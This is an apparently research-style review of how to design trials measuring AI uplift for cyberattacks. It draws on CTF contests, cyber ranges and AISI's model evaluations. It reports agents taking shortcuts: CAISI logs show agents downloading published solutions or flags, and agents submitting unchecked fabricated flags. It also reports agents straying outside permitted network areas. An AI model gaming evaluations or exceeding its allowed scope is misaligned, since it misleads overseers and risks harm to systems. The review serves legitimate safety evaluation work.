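| Study | Participants | AI and comparison | Tasks | Main result | Main weakness |
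|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Scott | 4 people, 3 of them with no coding experience | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) or web search, depending on the level | Two online games over a week | Quicker with single commands; misled by errors | Too few people and no published numbers |
| Wan and colleagues | 62 Meta employees, half security experts and half technical non-experts | Llama 3 405B, after a first session with search engines only | Two challenges, one hour each | Novices completed 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer; neither significant | Everyone used AI second |
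| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Leading 2025 chatbots, against a control arm without AI | Three attack chains, eight hours | On the easiest chain, 18 points of uplift for novices and 5 for technical participants; generally not significant | Almost nobody finished the harder chains |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models, against the internet only | Eight tasks, 101 attempts | 0.88 more steps (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71); combined analysis by task not significant | About 13 attempts per task |
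| Schachner and Wachter | 1 student with IT experience | AI agent framework, against a survey of 29 past contestants | Five competition challenges | Solved four of five | No control arm |

These results can't sensibly be averaged. A phase at Meta, a step in Che's tasks and a completed chain at RAND are different amounts of progress, and "novice" covers both people with technical jobs and people who had never written code. The three studies with numerical comparisons all estimate a gain for the less experienced participants. The two that also included more skilled people estimate a smaller gain, or a slight loss, for them. This is some evidence that less experienced people benefit more, but practice could explain the difference in Meta's study, because novices have more to learn from an hour of hacking than experts do.

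### When nearly everyone fails

The failures on RAND's harder chains don't prove that chatbots didn't help, because people may have improved without improving enough to succeed. Researchers call it a floor effect when a task is so hard that almost everyone scores zero.

A simple model shows how much the difficulty of the target affects uplift. Suppose hacking skill follows a bell curve, and AI improves everyone's performance by half a standard deviation. On a target that requires skill one standard deviation above average, the success rate rises from 16% to 31%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. On a target that requires skill three standard deviations above average, it rises from 0.13% to 0.62%, an uplift of half a percentage point. AI helps equally in both cases, but hardly anyone is close enough to succeeding on the harder target for that help to change the outcome.

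The harder target also leaves too few successes for a statistical test. A trial with 78 people in each arm would be about the size of RAND's. If nobody in the control arm finishes, at least six people in the AI arm have to finish for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. If AI quadruples the completion rate from 1% to 4%, an average of about three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm would finish. A trial of this size would detect that fourfold increase only about one time in twenty.

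Such an increase could matter outside the trial. If attackers made 10,000 attempts on similar targets, a rise from 1% to 4% would mean 400 break-ins instead of 100.

Still, the trial could have detected a large effect. If chatbots had enabled a fifth of the AI arm to finish one of the harder chains, RAND would have seen about 16 completions of it. Since nearly everyone failed, the trial is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most non-experts to complete difficult attack chains within eight hours. It can't rule out that they gave some help, especially with the earlier stages.

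Researchers can reduce floor effects by testing targets in advance and choosing some that a fair share of the control arm can finish. They can also score partial progress. No novice in Meta's study completed all four phases, but Wan and colleagues could still compare results because they counted completed phases. Che and colleagues did both, which may be why their study found a clearer gain than RAND's with a quarter as many participants and models of the same period.

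### From chatbots to agents

Results for the chatbots of 2025 are a poor guide to the agents of 2026. When RAND retested the tasks that the trial's participants had failed to solve, an agent solved every one with little guidance.

Agents remove several obstacles that held chatbot users back. An agent that runs its own commands can detect a failed attempt and try something else. If an agent had produced ChatGPT's nearly correct string from 2023, the target would have rejected it immediately, and the agent could have corrected it without the user seeing the mistake. According to Sperisen and colleagues, the person running RAND's retest needed no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity and mainly had to deal with stalled processes.

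The later success of agents probably depended on better models as well as on the ability to run commands. In 2024, Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server on their own. In 85 runs, every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed. The beginner in Schachner and Wachter's study had an agent with models from before mid-2025, and still spent ten hours on a challenge she couldn't solve.

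Few security testers still rely mainly on chatbots. *Beyond Automation* surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the previous year. Only 9% of those users relied mainly on a chat interface, while 54% mainly used general coding agents. In the controlled part of the study, 13 of the 20 people with a coding agent broke into the target's internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without a language model. This gain is far larger than any found in the chatbot studies, but it is not an update of RAND's estimates because the participants and targets were different.

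Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also changed its assessment. Hamin and Scott report that in January 2024 it expected AI to give unskilled attackers no advantage in moving between machines. By December 2026, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it was warning of a sudden jump in capability.

A new trial on RAND's old challenges would have a ceiling effect. If the agent solves a challenge every time, nearly everyone in the AI arm will succeed, whatever their skill, and the uplift will be close to the share of the control arm that fails. The trial would confirm that agents help, but it couldn't show whether one agent was better than another or whether the person directing it contributed anything.

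## Capture-the-flag challenges as trial tasks

Agents can now solve RAND's old challenges, so new trials need new ones, which can use the existing format of hacking contests. In a typical CTF, every team gets the same challenges. Each has a short description and something to attack or analyse, such as a program, a recording of network traffic or the address of a live service. A team that finds the flag submits it for points, and harder challenges are worth more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) puts picoCTF, a contest aimed at school students, at the easy end of the range and the contest at the DEF CON hacking conference at the hard end.

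Most contests sort their challenges into similar categories. In web challenges, players exploit a flaw in a site. In reverse engineering, they work out what a program does without its source code. In cryptography, they break a weak or misused cipher, and in forensics, they recover evidence from files or network traffic. In binary exploitation, usually called "pwn", they send input to a running program to make it do something its author didn't intend.

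Most of these challenges are stand-alone puzzles that test one or two skills. Attacking a full target machine is closer to a real intrusion, because the player has to find out what the machine runs, gain a foothold and then obtain administrator rights. Hack The Box listed "Machines" as a separate category in its 2026 contest for company teams. A machine also takes longer, and if a player gets stuck at the first stage, researchers learn nothing about how they would do at the later ones. In an eight-hour session, a participant might attempt eight puzzles but only one or two machines. Networks of several machines are even more realistic, but harder to build.

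### Building a task set

The skills tested should match the threat. If researchers are worried about novices breaking into small companies, web flaws and privilege escalation matter more than blockchain puzzles. The choice of skills can greatly change the result. NeuroGrid, a 2025 contest covered below, included forensics and secure-coding challenges, neither of which mainly test breaking into systems. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that teams with AI agents solved the forensics challenges at 1.68 times the rate of human-only teams and the secure-coding challenges at 5.15 times the rate.

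Researchers then need to pilot the tasks on people like the intended participants. A small pilot measures difficulty only roughly, but well enough to reject tasks that nearly everyone or nearly no one can solve. If 8 of 20 testers solve a task, for example, the true rate could be from about 22% to 61%. Some testers should use AI, because difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for models. Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the challenges from a live contest. The agents did better than the human teams on one cryptography challenge (75% against 51%) but worse on reverse engineering, by about 10 percentage points.

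In a parallel-group trial, both arms can attempt the same tasks, so researchers don't need to match the tasks. The order still matters, since people tire. With four tasks, researchers can use the orders 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123 equally often in both arms, so that each task appears equally often in each position. In a crossover, they also have to rotate which tasks people attempt with AI.

Each participant should have a separate copy of the target with its own flag. This exposes participants who share answers and makes flags from published solutions useless, although the published methods will still work.

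Researchers can write new challenges, as the organisers of Tang's contest did, so that participants can't look up published solution methods, and keep the challenges private afterwards. But participants who paste a private challenge into a commercial chatbot also share it with the provider. Researchers who want to reuse the challenge need an agreement that the provider won't train on those conversations.

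### Why a moderately difficult task tells more

A hypothetical trial has 100 people in each arm and two tasks. On the hard task, 2% of the control arm and 5% of the AI arm succeed. On the moderate task, 40% of the control arm and 60% of the AI arm succeed.

| | Hard task | Moderate task |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 2 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| AI arm | 5 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Uplift (95% interval) | 3 points (−2 to 8) | 20 points (6 to 34) |
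| Ratio of success rates (95% interval) | 2.5 (0.5 to 12.6) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.0) |
| People needed per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference | about 590 | about 95 |

The hard task has the higher ratio, but only two people in the control arm solved it. If one more had succeeded, the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 1.7. The result is compatible with AI halving the chance of success or multiplying it by twelve.

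AI may have helped about equally on both tasks. If skill follows a bell curve, a rise from 2% to 5% corresponds to an improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, and a rise from 40% to 60% corresponds to an improvement of 0.51.

Tasks can also be too easy. In an April 2025 contest between AI agents and humans, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so those five tied and could not be ranked by skill. A trial that includes both novices and professionals therefore needs tasks at several levels of difficulty.

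### Published and memorised solutions

After a contest, players often publish explanations of how they solved the challenges, which can bias a trial that reuses those challenges. Control participants with web search can find the explanations too, which may raise success in both arms and hide any uplift. A model that memorised the solution during training helps only the AI arm, so the trial overstates how much AI would help against an unfamiliar target.

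Most evidence on the size of the problem comes from tests of agents working alone. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, searched its logs from a benchmark of 40 past contest challenges and found agents downloading published solutions, and sometimes the flag itself. Agents succeeded this way in at least 0.3% of attempts. Separately, CAISI had left a flag in a configuration file that the agents could read.

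Other tests suggest a larger effect. *CTFusion* (2026) tested agents on challenges from contests still in progress, for which no solutions yet existed. The agents solved 6.3% of these, compared with 14.4% of the challenges in an older public collection, though the live challenges may have been harder. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions, which is stronger evidence. However, *AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without them.

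A correct flag doesn't show how it was obtained. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models. They found evidence of a real attack in the logs for only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. The rest were not all shortcuts. Reviewers looked at 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled only nine from training. These counts may understate memorisation, because a model that remembers a method can still carry out every step of the attack.

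### Hints and puzzle tricks

A challenge description often gives the player information that a real attacker would have to find. A player who reads that a login page accepts whatever the browser sends without checking it already knows where to look and roughly what to try. Even the label "web, easy" reveals that a flaw exists, what kind it is and that a beginner can probably exploit it.

Hints could bias the measured uplift in either direction. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain, and a hint that gives everyone the first step would remove much of that gain. But a complete written description could inflate uplift, because participants can use it as a prompt. The most common strategy that Tang and colleagues observed was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". An intruder on a real network has no such text to paste.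 Researchers can measure the effect of hints by randomly varying them within each arm.

Contest authors also like tricks that intruders rarely meet, such as a message hidden in the pixels of a picture or a cipher invented for the contest. Askarov (2025) reports that standard CTF collections include relatively little social engineering (deceiving people into granting access). *Beyond Automation* points out that testers in open-ended work must choose which weaknesses to pursue and decide when they have enough evidence, and stand-alone challenges leave out much of this judgement. Uplift on CTF challenges is therefore better evidence about exploiting a given weakness than about running an intrusion.

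### An AI assistant in a live contest

Tang and colleagues built a chat assistant on several Claude models and recorded how players used it during a 24-hour university contest. Of the 95 players, 41 joined the study, and the researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and most said they preferred to understand a command before running it. In practice, they often handed whole challenges to the AI. When it suggested a command or code, participants replied with the output after a median of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions.

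Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for those with less. Among people who had little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with little of either. Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the measure also reflects hacking practice and persistence. The results therefore don't establish that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking.

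Refusals were also concentrated, with 91% of them in the logs of people who had little AI experience. One player had simply asked for a target's social security number. A challenge's story can therefore affect how often the model refuses, which in turn can affect the measured uplift.

The contest had no control arm, so the study can't estimate uplift. The study also tested agents on the same challenges, and the best one scored enough points for second place. Its developers then had it retry the five challenges it had failed, with occasional help from a person, and it solved two more, enough for first place. At least some of the help mattered, since a person supplied a file that a firewall had blocked. But nobody gave the agent the same extra attempts without help, so some of the gain may have come from the extra attempts.

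### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid over 72 hours in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine categories. Teams with AI agents and human-only teams entered separate events. The company calls this the largest controlled comparison of its kind, although it did not assign teams to the events at random.

| | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted at least one challenge | 120 | 958 |
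| Solved at least one | 87 (72.5%) | 441 (46%) |
| Average share of challenges solved, among teams that solved any | 27% | 16% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human teams. Hack The Box calculated this by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few humans solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human teams 20%, and the rates for another challenge are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5, but the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 2.1 times as high. The figures in the table imply an overall ratio of about 2.7 for all active teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, it was 1.7.

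None of these ratios estimates uplift, because the teams chose their own group. A similar gap could appear even if AI made no difference. For example, if serious teams solved 30% of the challenges and casual teams solved 2%, and 60% of the AI teams but only 20% of the human teams were serious, the AI teams would average 19% and the human teams 8%, close to the gap in NeuroGrid. It seems plausible that people willing to set up an agent for a contest were more committed than the average entrant to an open event, where more than half of the active teams solved nothing.

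Other biases could have made AI look less useful. The strongest hackers may have preferred the human-only event, and some entrants in that event may have used AI anyway. *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of a leading international team, says AI bans are almost impossible to enforce in open online contests.

It is also unclear what the treatment was. Hack The Box describes the AI teams as humans working with AI. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), whose entry came fifth in the AI event, calls it an "AI-only" contest and describes a mostly supervisory role of starting agents and encouraging them when they gave up. NeuroGrid is therefore closer to a comparison between supervised agents and people than to one between people with and without AI.

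Hack The Box reports that among the top 5% of teams, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate narrowed to a ratio of 1.69, while they were about four times as fast. But 5% of 120 teams is only six. The speed figures also count only teams that solved a challenge, so they exclude the time other teams spent on it without solving it.

The company sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in how people read these results. Its report advises employers to train staff to direct AI and to invest in realistic challenges. This interest is no reason to reject the company's counts, but its advice about hiring and careers goes well beyond what an unrandomised contest can support.

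### Agents in a contest for company teams

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, is more cautious. It covers three years of the company's annual contest for business teams. In 2026, 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25, had a total of 93 accounts designated as agents. Only 46 of these accounts were active, and agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags.

Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove that agents made the teams better. Strong teams may adopt agents sooner. Teams could also have up to 30 players, and a large team is more likely to include someone who runs an agent and to finish near the top. The other teams also weren't a no-AI control group, because the rules let everyone use AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as writing scripts.

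The median solve came 26.1 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, and the number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 2 to 15. The challenges, entrants and tools all changed over those years, so Hack The Box does not attribute the change to AI alone.

### Six years of picoCTF

*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed the picoCTF contests run by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security institute, from 2021 to 2026. The 2026 contest had 14,286 participants. The share of competitors who solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% in earlier years to more than 18% in 2026. The median time until someone first solved a hard challenge was between 40 and 340 minutes in earlier years and 5 minutes in 2026. All of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, a ceiling effect that meant only speed separated them.

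CyLab didn't record who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues infer the cause of the fast solves in 2026 by ruling out alternatives. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but these solves began as soon as the contest opened. Kearns and colleagues also judge that the challenges were no easier than before, which is harder to check from outside. AI is the most likely explanation for such a sudden change, but without usage records, the data can't be used to measure how much any group gained.

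Some participants told CyLab that their agents had found fabricated flags online and submitted them without checking. Those submissions fail, but trial designers have a greater problem because recent contest records no longer show what people can do without AI. A designer who sees that 18% of the 2026 field solved a challenge might expect a similar rate in the control arm. If the rate without AI is still nearer 6%, a control arm of 50 people would have about three successes instead of nine.

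## Cyber ranges and emulated company networks

A cyber range is a whole network in which the player has to work out which machines matter, whereas a CTF challenge usually presents one target that the player knows is flawed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned the RAND trial, uses both to test AI models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, even expert-level CTFs test particular skills in isolation, while real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts days or weeks.

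*CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, uses complete attack scenarios because models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the risk from AI. Its evidence seems to suggest that they overstate it, since a model can do well on these tests and still fail at a full intrusion.

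### What a range contains

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a range that the US Department of Defense and Sandia National Laboratories used for an experiment with professional attackers. The range had 50 machines, half running Windows and half Linux. The researchers created 130 user accounts, 15 of them with administrator rights over the Windows network, and sorted them into departments such as sales and human resources. Staff then used the network for a while so that its files and logs would resemble those of a network in regular use.

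Accounts and permissions make a network harder to attack than the same number of separate machines. Each account gives access to only some machines, so an attacker who gets a password still has to find out where it works and whether that access is useful.

Some ranges also simulate users. GAMBiT, a research project on attackers' mental biases, ran three experiments on an imitation of a mid-sized company's network, with about 40 machines. Software continuously generated web browsing, emails and file transfers, which camouflaged the participants' activity (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*).

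The GAMBiT researchers also planted dead ends, including accounts whose names falsely suggested administrator rights and files with memorable names but no useful contents. Dead ends matter for uplift because an attacker can lose hours to them. A model might help a novice recognise one and move on, or it might keep suggesting new ways to open a worthless file. A CTF is a poor test of this because most of what it contains is relevant to solving it.

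Reaching the objective also takes more steps. GAMBiT's participants had to get into the network, map it, decide which machines were valuable and copy sensitive files. They received a new objective every four hours, such as obtaining finance records.

### Building a range for a trial

In GAMBiT, every participant's copy of the network used the same internal addresses, so researchers could compare two people's commands line by line. Resetting a copy is harder than resetting a single machine because the machines keep records of one another. If a workstation returns to last week's state and the server that checks its logins does not, the two may fail to authenticate each other. Researchers therefore have to restore every machine in the network to the same point in time.

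Participants should also start from the same machine with the same tools, or differences in equipment will look like differences in skill. The Tularosa and GAMBiT studies both used Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hundreds of security tools. Tularosa participants could request other publicly available tools in advance, and everyone received them. Each attack laptop also held 65 gigabytes of installable software, so it never had to connect to the internet. Participants looked things up on a second laptop.

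Two laptops would suit a chatbot trial, since the AI arm could use the chatbot on one and attack the range from the other, which would stay offline. An agent, however, has to run commands on the attack machine, and the leading models mostly run on their developers' servers, so that machine needs a connection out of the range. Researchers can restrict the connection to the model's address, but they also have to check that the agent can't reach other systems through it.

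Logging should cover both the attacker's machine and the targets. GAMBiT recorded keystrokes, copied text, commands, network traffic and the alerts from an intrusion detection system. But the keylogger ran only on the starting machine, so researchers have to infer from network traffic what participants did on the machines they broke into. ASCEND, a project at the American research institute SRI, logged the targets as well. *ASCEND Cognitive Task Analysis Study* (Gluck, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) lists records of every login and every web page the target served, including pages containing flags. The researchers left connections unencrypted where possible so that they could read the traffic, but this made the network less realistic.

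In a trial with AI agents, researchers also need the agent's own log, because a keylogger would miss the commands the agent runs by itself. All the records need a common clock so that researchers can match each command to its effect on the target. The Tularosa network had a time server for this purpose, and participants were not allowed to attack it.

These logs take up a lot of space. GAMBiT's third experiment produced 2.8 terabytes from 20 people, or 140 gigabytes each. The Tularosa study collected about 1.6 terabytes, 95% of it screen video.

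GAMBiT declared certain parts of the network off-limits and used firewall rules and monitoring software to detect violations. In *Beyond Automation*, many people with an agent strayed outside the permitted area, so a trial with agents should block traffic to off-limits areas as well as record it.

Before each session, a script can run the known attack steps on every copy of the network and confirm that each step works. This finds faults such as a server that failed to start or a password that someone forgot to reset. It won't find an unintended shortcut, which may be present in every copy, because the intended route still works. The script should therefore also try actions that ought to fail, such as connecting directly from the attack machine to a protected server.

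### Professionals facing decoys

The Tularosa study tested whether decoys, fake machines that imitate real ones, hinder attackers. Its researchers believed it was the largest controlled experiment of its kind. The 132 participants were professional red teamers recruited through companies in several American states, and each worked alone for two days.

On the first day, the researchers divided participants into four groups. Two groups attacked a network with 50 decoys and 50 real machines, and two attacked a network without decoys. The researchers warned one group in each pair that deception might be in use. On the second day, everyone attacked a new variation of the network without a warning. The group that had started with neither decoys nor a warning now faced decoys, and the other three did not. The two groups that never received a warning therefore form a crossover, since one faced decoys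 on the first day and the other on the second.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues mainly report the study's design and what participants believed about deception. On a scale from 1 (definitely no deception) to 5 (definitely deception), participants who faced decoys on the first day averaged 3.60, and the others averaged 2.19. The average was 3.21 with the warning and 2.58 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. These ratings show that participants noticed the decoys, but not that the decoys slowed them down. In later analyses of attackers' behaviour, decoys combined with a truthful warning had the greatest effect.

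Up to ten people took part in each session, in private cubicles in one room. Where possible, the researchers put everyone in a session under the same condition so that nobody could tip off a person in another group. The drawback is that anything unusual about a session, such as a slow network, then affects only one condition. The usual correction divides the number of participants by

1 + (people per session − 1) × share of the variation in results that comes from the session

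If that share were 5% and every session had ten people under one condition, the 132 participants would provide about as much information as 91 people tested independently.

The researchers also decided against flags because they feared that flags would reveal which machines were decoys, or reward participants for attacking them. Without flags, some participants were unsure when they had finished, and the researchers had to work harder to judge success. An uplift trial has no decoys to conceal, so it has less reason to leave flags out.

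The professionals in the study worked alone and had one day per network, whereas most of them normally worked in groups of two or three on jobs lasting one or two weeks. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues chose individual work to get a larger sample, and call the one-day limit "a monetary necessity". AI could plausibly help a lone tester more than a team, because it can fill gaps in knowledge that a colleague would otherwise cover. A trial with individuals may therefore overstate the uplift for professional teams.

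*The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data*, a paper on lessons from the Tularosa study, argues that contests rarely aim to measure human performance and are no substitute for controlled experiments. The study supports this argument because its researchers gave every participant the same tools, time and network, which no contest does.

### The GAMBiT and ASCEND experiments

GAMBiT's three experiments ran between July 2024 and March 2025, with 19, 20 and 20 skilled attackers. Each attacker spent two eight-hour days on the network. The first and third experiments included the planted dead ends and other lures, which the researchers call triggers. The second had none and served as the control.

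Beltz and colleagues say that comparing runs with and without triggers isolates the triggers' causal effect. The design doesn't fully support this, because the researchers ran the conditions in different months instead of assigning people to them at random. The second group may have been more or less skilled than the others. It also completed hourly surveys about reasoning and mood, which the first group did not. Running conditions in different months would be a bigger problem in an AI trial, because the model might change between experiments. Researchers who can recruit only 20 people at a time can still assign ten to each arm in every round.

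According to IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3*, which describes the third experiment's data, more skilled participants made more progress. This result is unsurprising but useful, because if experts did no better than weaker attackers on a range, it would probably be measuring luck or patience, and researchers would have little reason to expect it to detect uplift.

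In the ASCEND study, Gluck and colleagues spent four and a half hours with each of five experts, mostly interviewing them about how they approach CTFs. Each expert also attempted two short challenges on an instrumented test range while thinking aloud, with 30 minutes in total for both. The study tested no hypotheses and had no control group. Its method would suit preparing for a trial, because a few experts talking through their choices can reveal misleading instructions or an unintended route before the researchers use up scarcer participants.

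Thinking aloud works less well in the main trial than in small pilots. In the pilot studies before Tularosa, trained observers in the room could ask participants what they meant. This was impractical with Tularosa's more than 130 participants, so Ferguson-Walter and colleagues asked them to note their plans in a chat program instead. Participants varied widely in how they used it.

### The cost in participant days

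The Tularosa study used 264 participant days, and the three GAMBiT experiments used 118. A trial with 95 people in each of two arms, the number needed for the moderate task described earlier, would use 380 participant days if each attempt took two days. If professionals cost $1,000 a day, that would be $380,000, excluding the work of building the network.

A trial the size of one GAMBiT experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect. With ten professionals in each arm, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 1.3 standard deviations, which would lift the average participant above 90% of the control arm. If all 20 instead worked one day with AI and one day without, and their scores on the two days had a correlation of 0.6, the trial would have the same chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations. This would take the same number of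 participant days, but each attempt would last one day instead of two, and the usual drawbacks of a crossover would apply.

The Tularosa researchers also took steps that a trial with scarce professionals could copy. They promised participants that employers would not see their performance, which gave people less reason to decline to take part or to act cautiously. They required everyone to keep the network's weaknesses secret, so that later participants would not know them in advance. *Beyond Automation* shows that a randomised AI trial on a range is feasible, but its 40 participants had only eight hours each.

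### AISI's ranges

AISI has built several ranges to test models working alone. In "The Last Ones", the attacker has to break through a small, weakly defended company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, in 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. "Cooling Tower" imitates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports later results for both ranges.

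"Zero Energy" is AISI's hardest range to date. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It took five months to design, build and secure (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

| Range | Length | Complete solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, an estimated 20 human hours | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April 2026, later 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
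| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April 2026, later 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No planned route | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If Mythos Preview's ability on The Last Ones had not changed between the two rounds, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would still occur by chance about 37% of the time. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. But the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

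A failure can also be misleading. When Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, it got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial equipment, so AISI didn't treat this as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest account of Zero Energy, a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research and kept its corporate, management and research accounts in three separate systems. The models began on a Kali Linux machine with no login details for the company's network and had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. A program can check this password, much as it would check a flag. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model fees, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

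Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a similar company would be. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would make the models refuse such requests from the public. The machines ran automated security software, but nobody watched the network or responded to alerts. Some of Windows's password protection was off because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Zorz reports that a router error let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they could have broken in.

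AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders either, and models paid no penalty for setting off alerts.

A range without a planted route is more realistic, but it makes partial progress harder to measure in human trials. The designers of The Last Ones wrote 32 steps, so AISI could report that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of them in April. Zero Energy has no such list. If most participants in a trial failed to reach the administrator's password, researchers would have to work out from the logs how far each person had got, and people on different routes would be hard to compare.

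### From model runs to human uplift

None of these runs measured uplift, because no people took part. AISI gave the models only the objective, which suggests that a novice with the same model, starting position and disabled safeguards could get a similar result by passing on the objective. But the runs don't show how many novices could solve the range without AI, or what an expert could add. AISI says that a person steering the agent might improve the results.

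The 20 human hours for The Last Ones are AISI's estimate, not a measured time, and average about 38 minutes per step. Someone who makes an estimate already knowing the route can easily leave out the time a newcomer would lose to dead ends. If professionals lost another half hour on each step, the total would be 36 hours.

A human trial on the range with 20 professionals would take about 50 participant days if each person needed 20 hours and 90 if each needed 36, assuming eight-hour days. Timing a few professionals in a pilot would show which figure is closer.

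## Known and unknown vulnerabilities as trial tasks

The models had to do original security research to solve Zero Energy, whereas most test networks contain publicly known flaws. Many attackers can break in through a known flaw but could not find a new one, so a trial needs to specify which ability it tests. A trial could set any of four tasks.

| Task | What the participant receives | What counts as success | Attackers it represents | How AI could help |
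|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing exploit | A target and working attack code | Control of the target, proved by a flag | Opportunists with little skill | Adjusting the code's settings and explaining errors |
| Writing an exploit for a documented flaw | A target, a public description of the flaw and sometimes the patch | A flag reached through that flaw | Criminals who target organisations that are slow to install updates | Working out the cause of the flaw, then writing and debugging code |
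| Finding a planted flaw | A program in which researchers have hidden a flaw | An input that triggers the flaw, or a correct report of it | Attackers who study custom software that few others have examined | Reading a lot of code and suggesting where to look |
| Finding an unknown flaw | Current software, unaltered | A flaw that experts confirm and the vendor did not know about | States and firms that sell attack tools | Searching many programs cheaply |

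Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on better programmers for exploit code, even for known flaws, and that AI agents now write and run such code on demand. A trial that gives every participant a working exploit would not measure this gain.

Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it. An input that crashes a program shows that a flaw exists, but turning the crash into control of the machine usually takes much more work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 genuine bugs in the Firefox browser. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. A trial that counts a crash as success could therefore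 give a very different result from one that requires a flag.

Success rates also depend on how much information is supplied. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws with four levels of help. Agents receive only the code at the lowest level. The next levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of where the program crashes, and finally the patch. An agent succeeds if its input crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9% with the description.

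Unintended routes into the target are a risk here too. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications. One agent did better without descriptions of the flaws than with them, because it found easier flaws than the intended ones. Researchers should report both total break-ins and those through the intended flaw.

Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up each application and reproduce its exploit. Participants would receive a working target, but they might still have time for only one documented flaw in an eight-hour session.

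### Known flaws and training cutoffs

Known flaws, like old CTF solutions, may be in a model's training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, its output referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. The usual remedy is to choose flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end.

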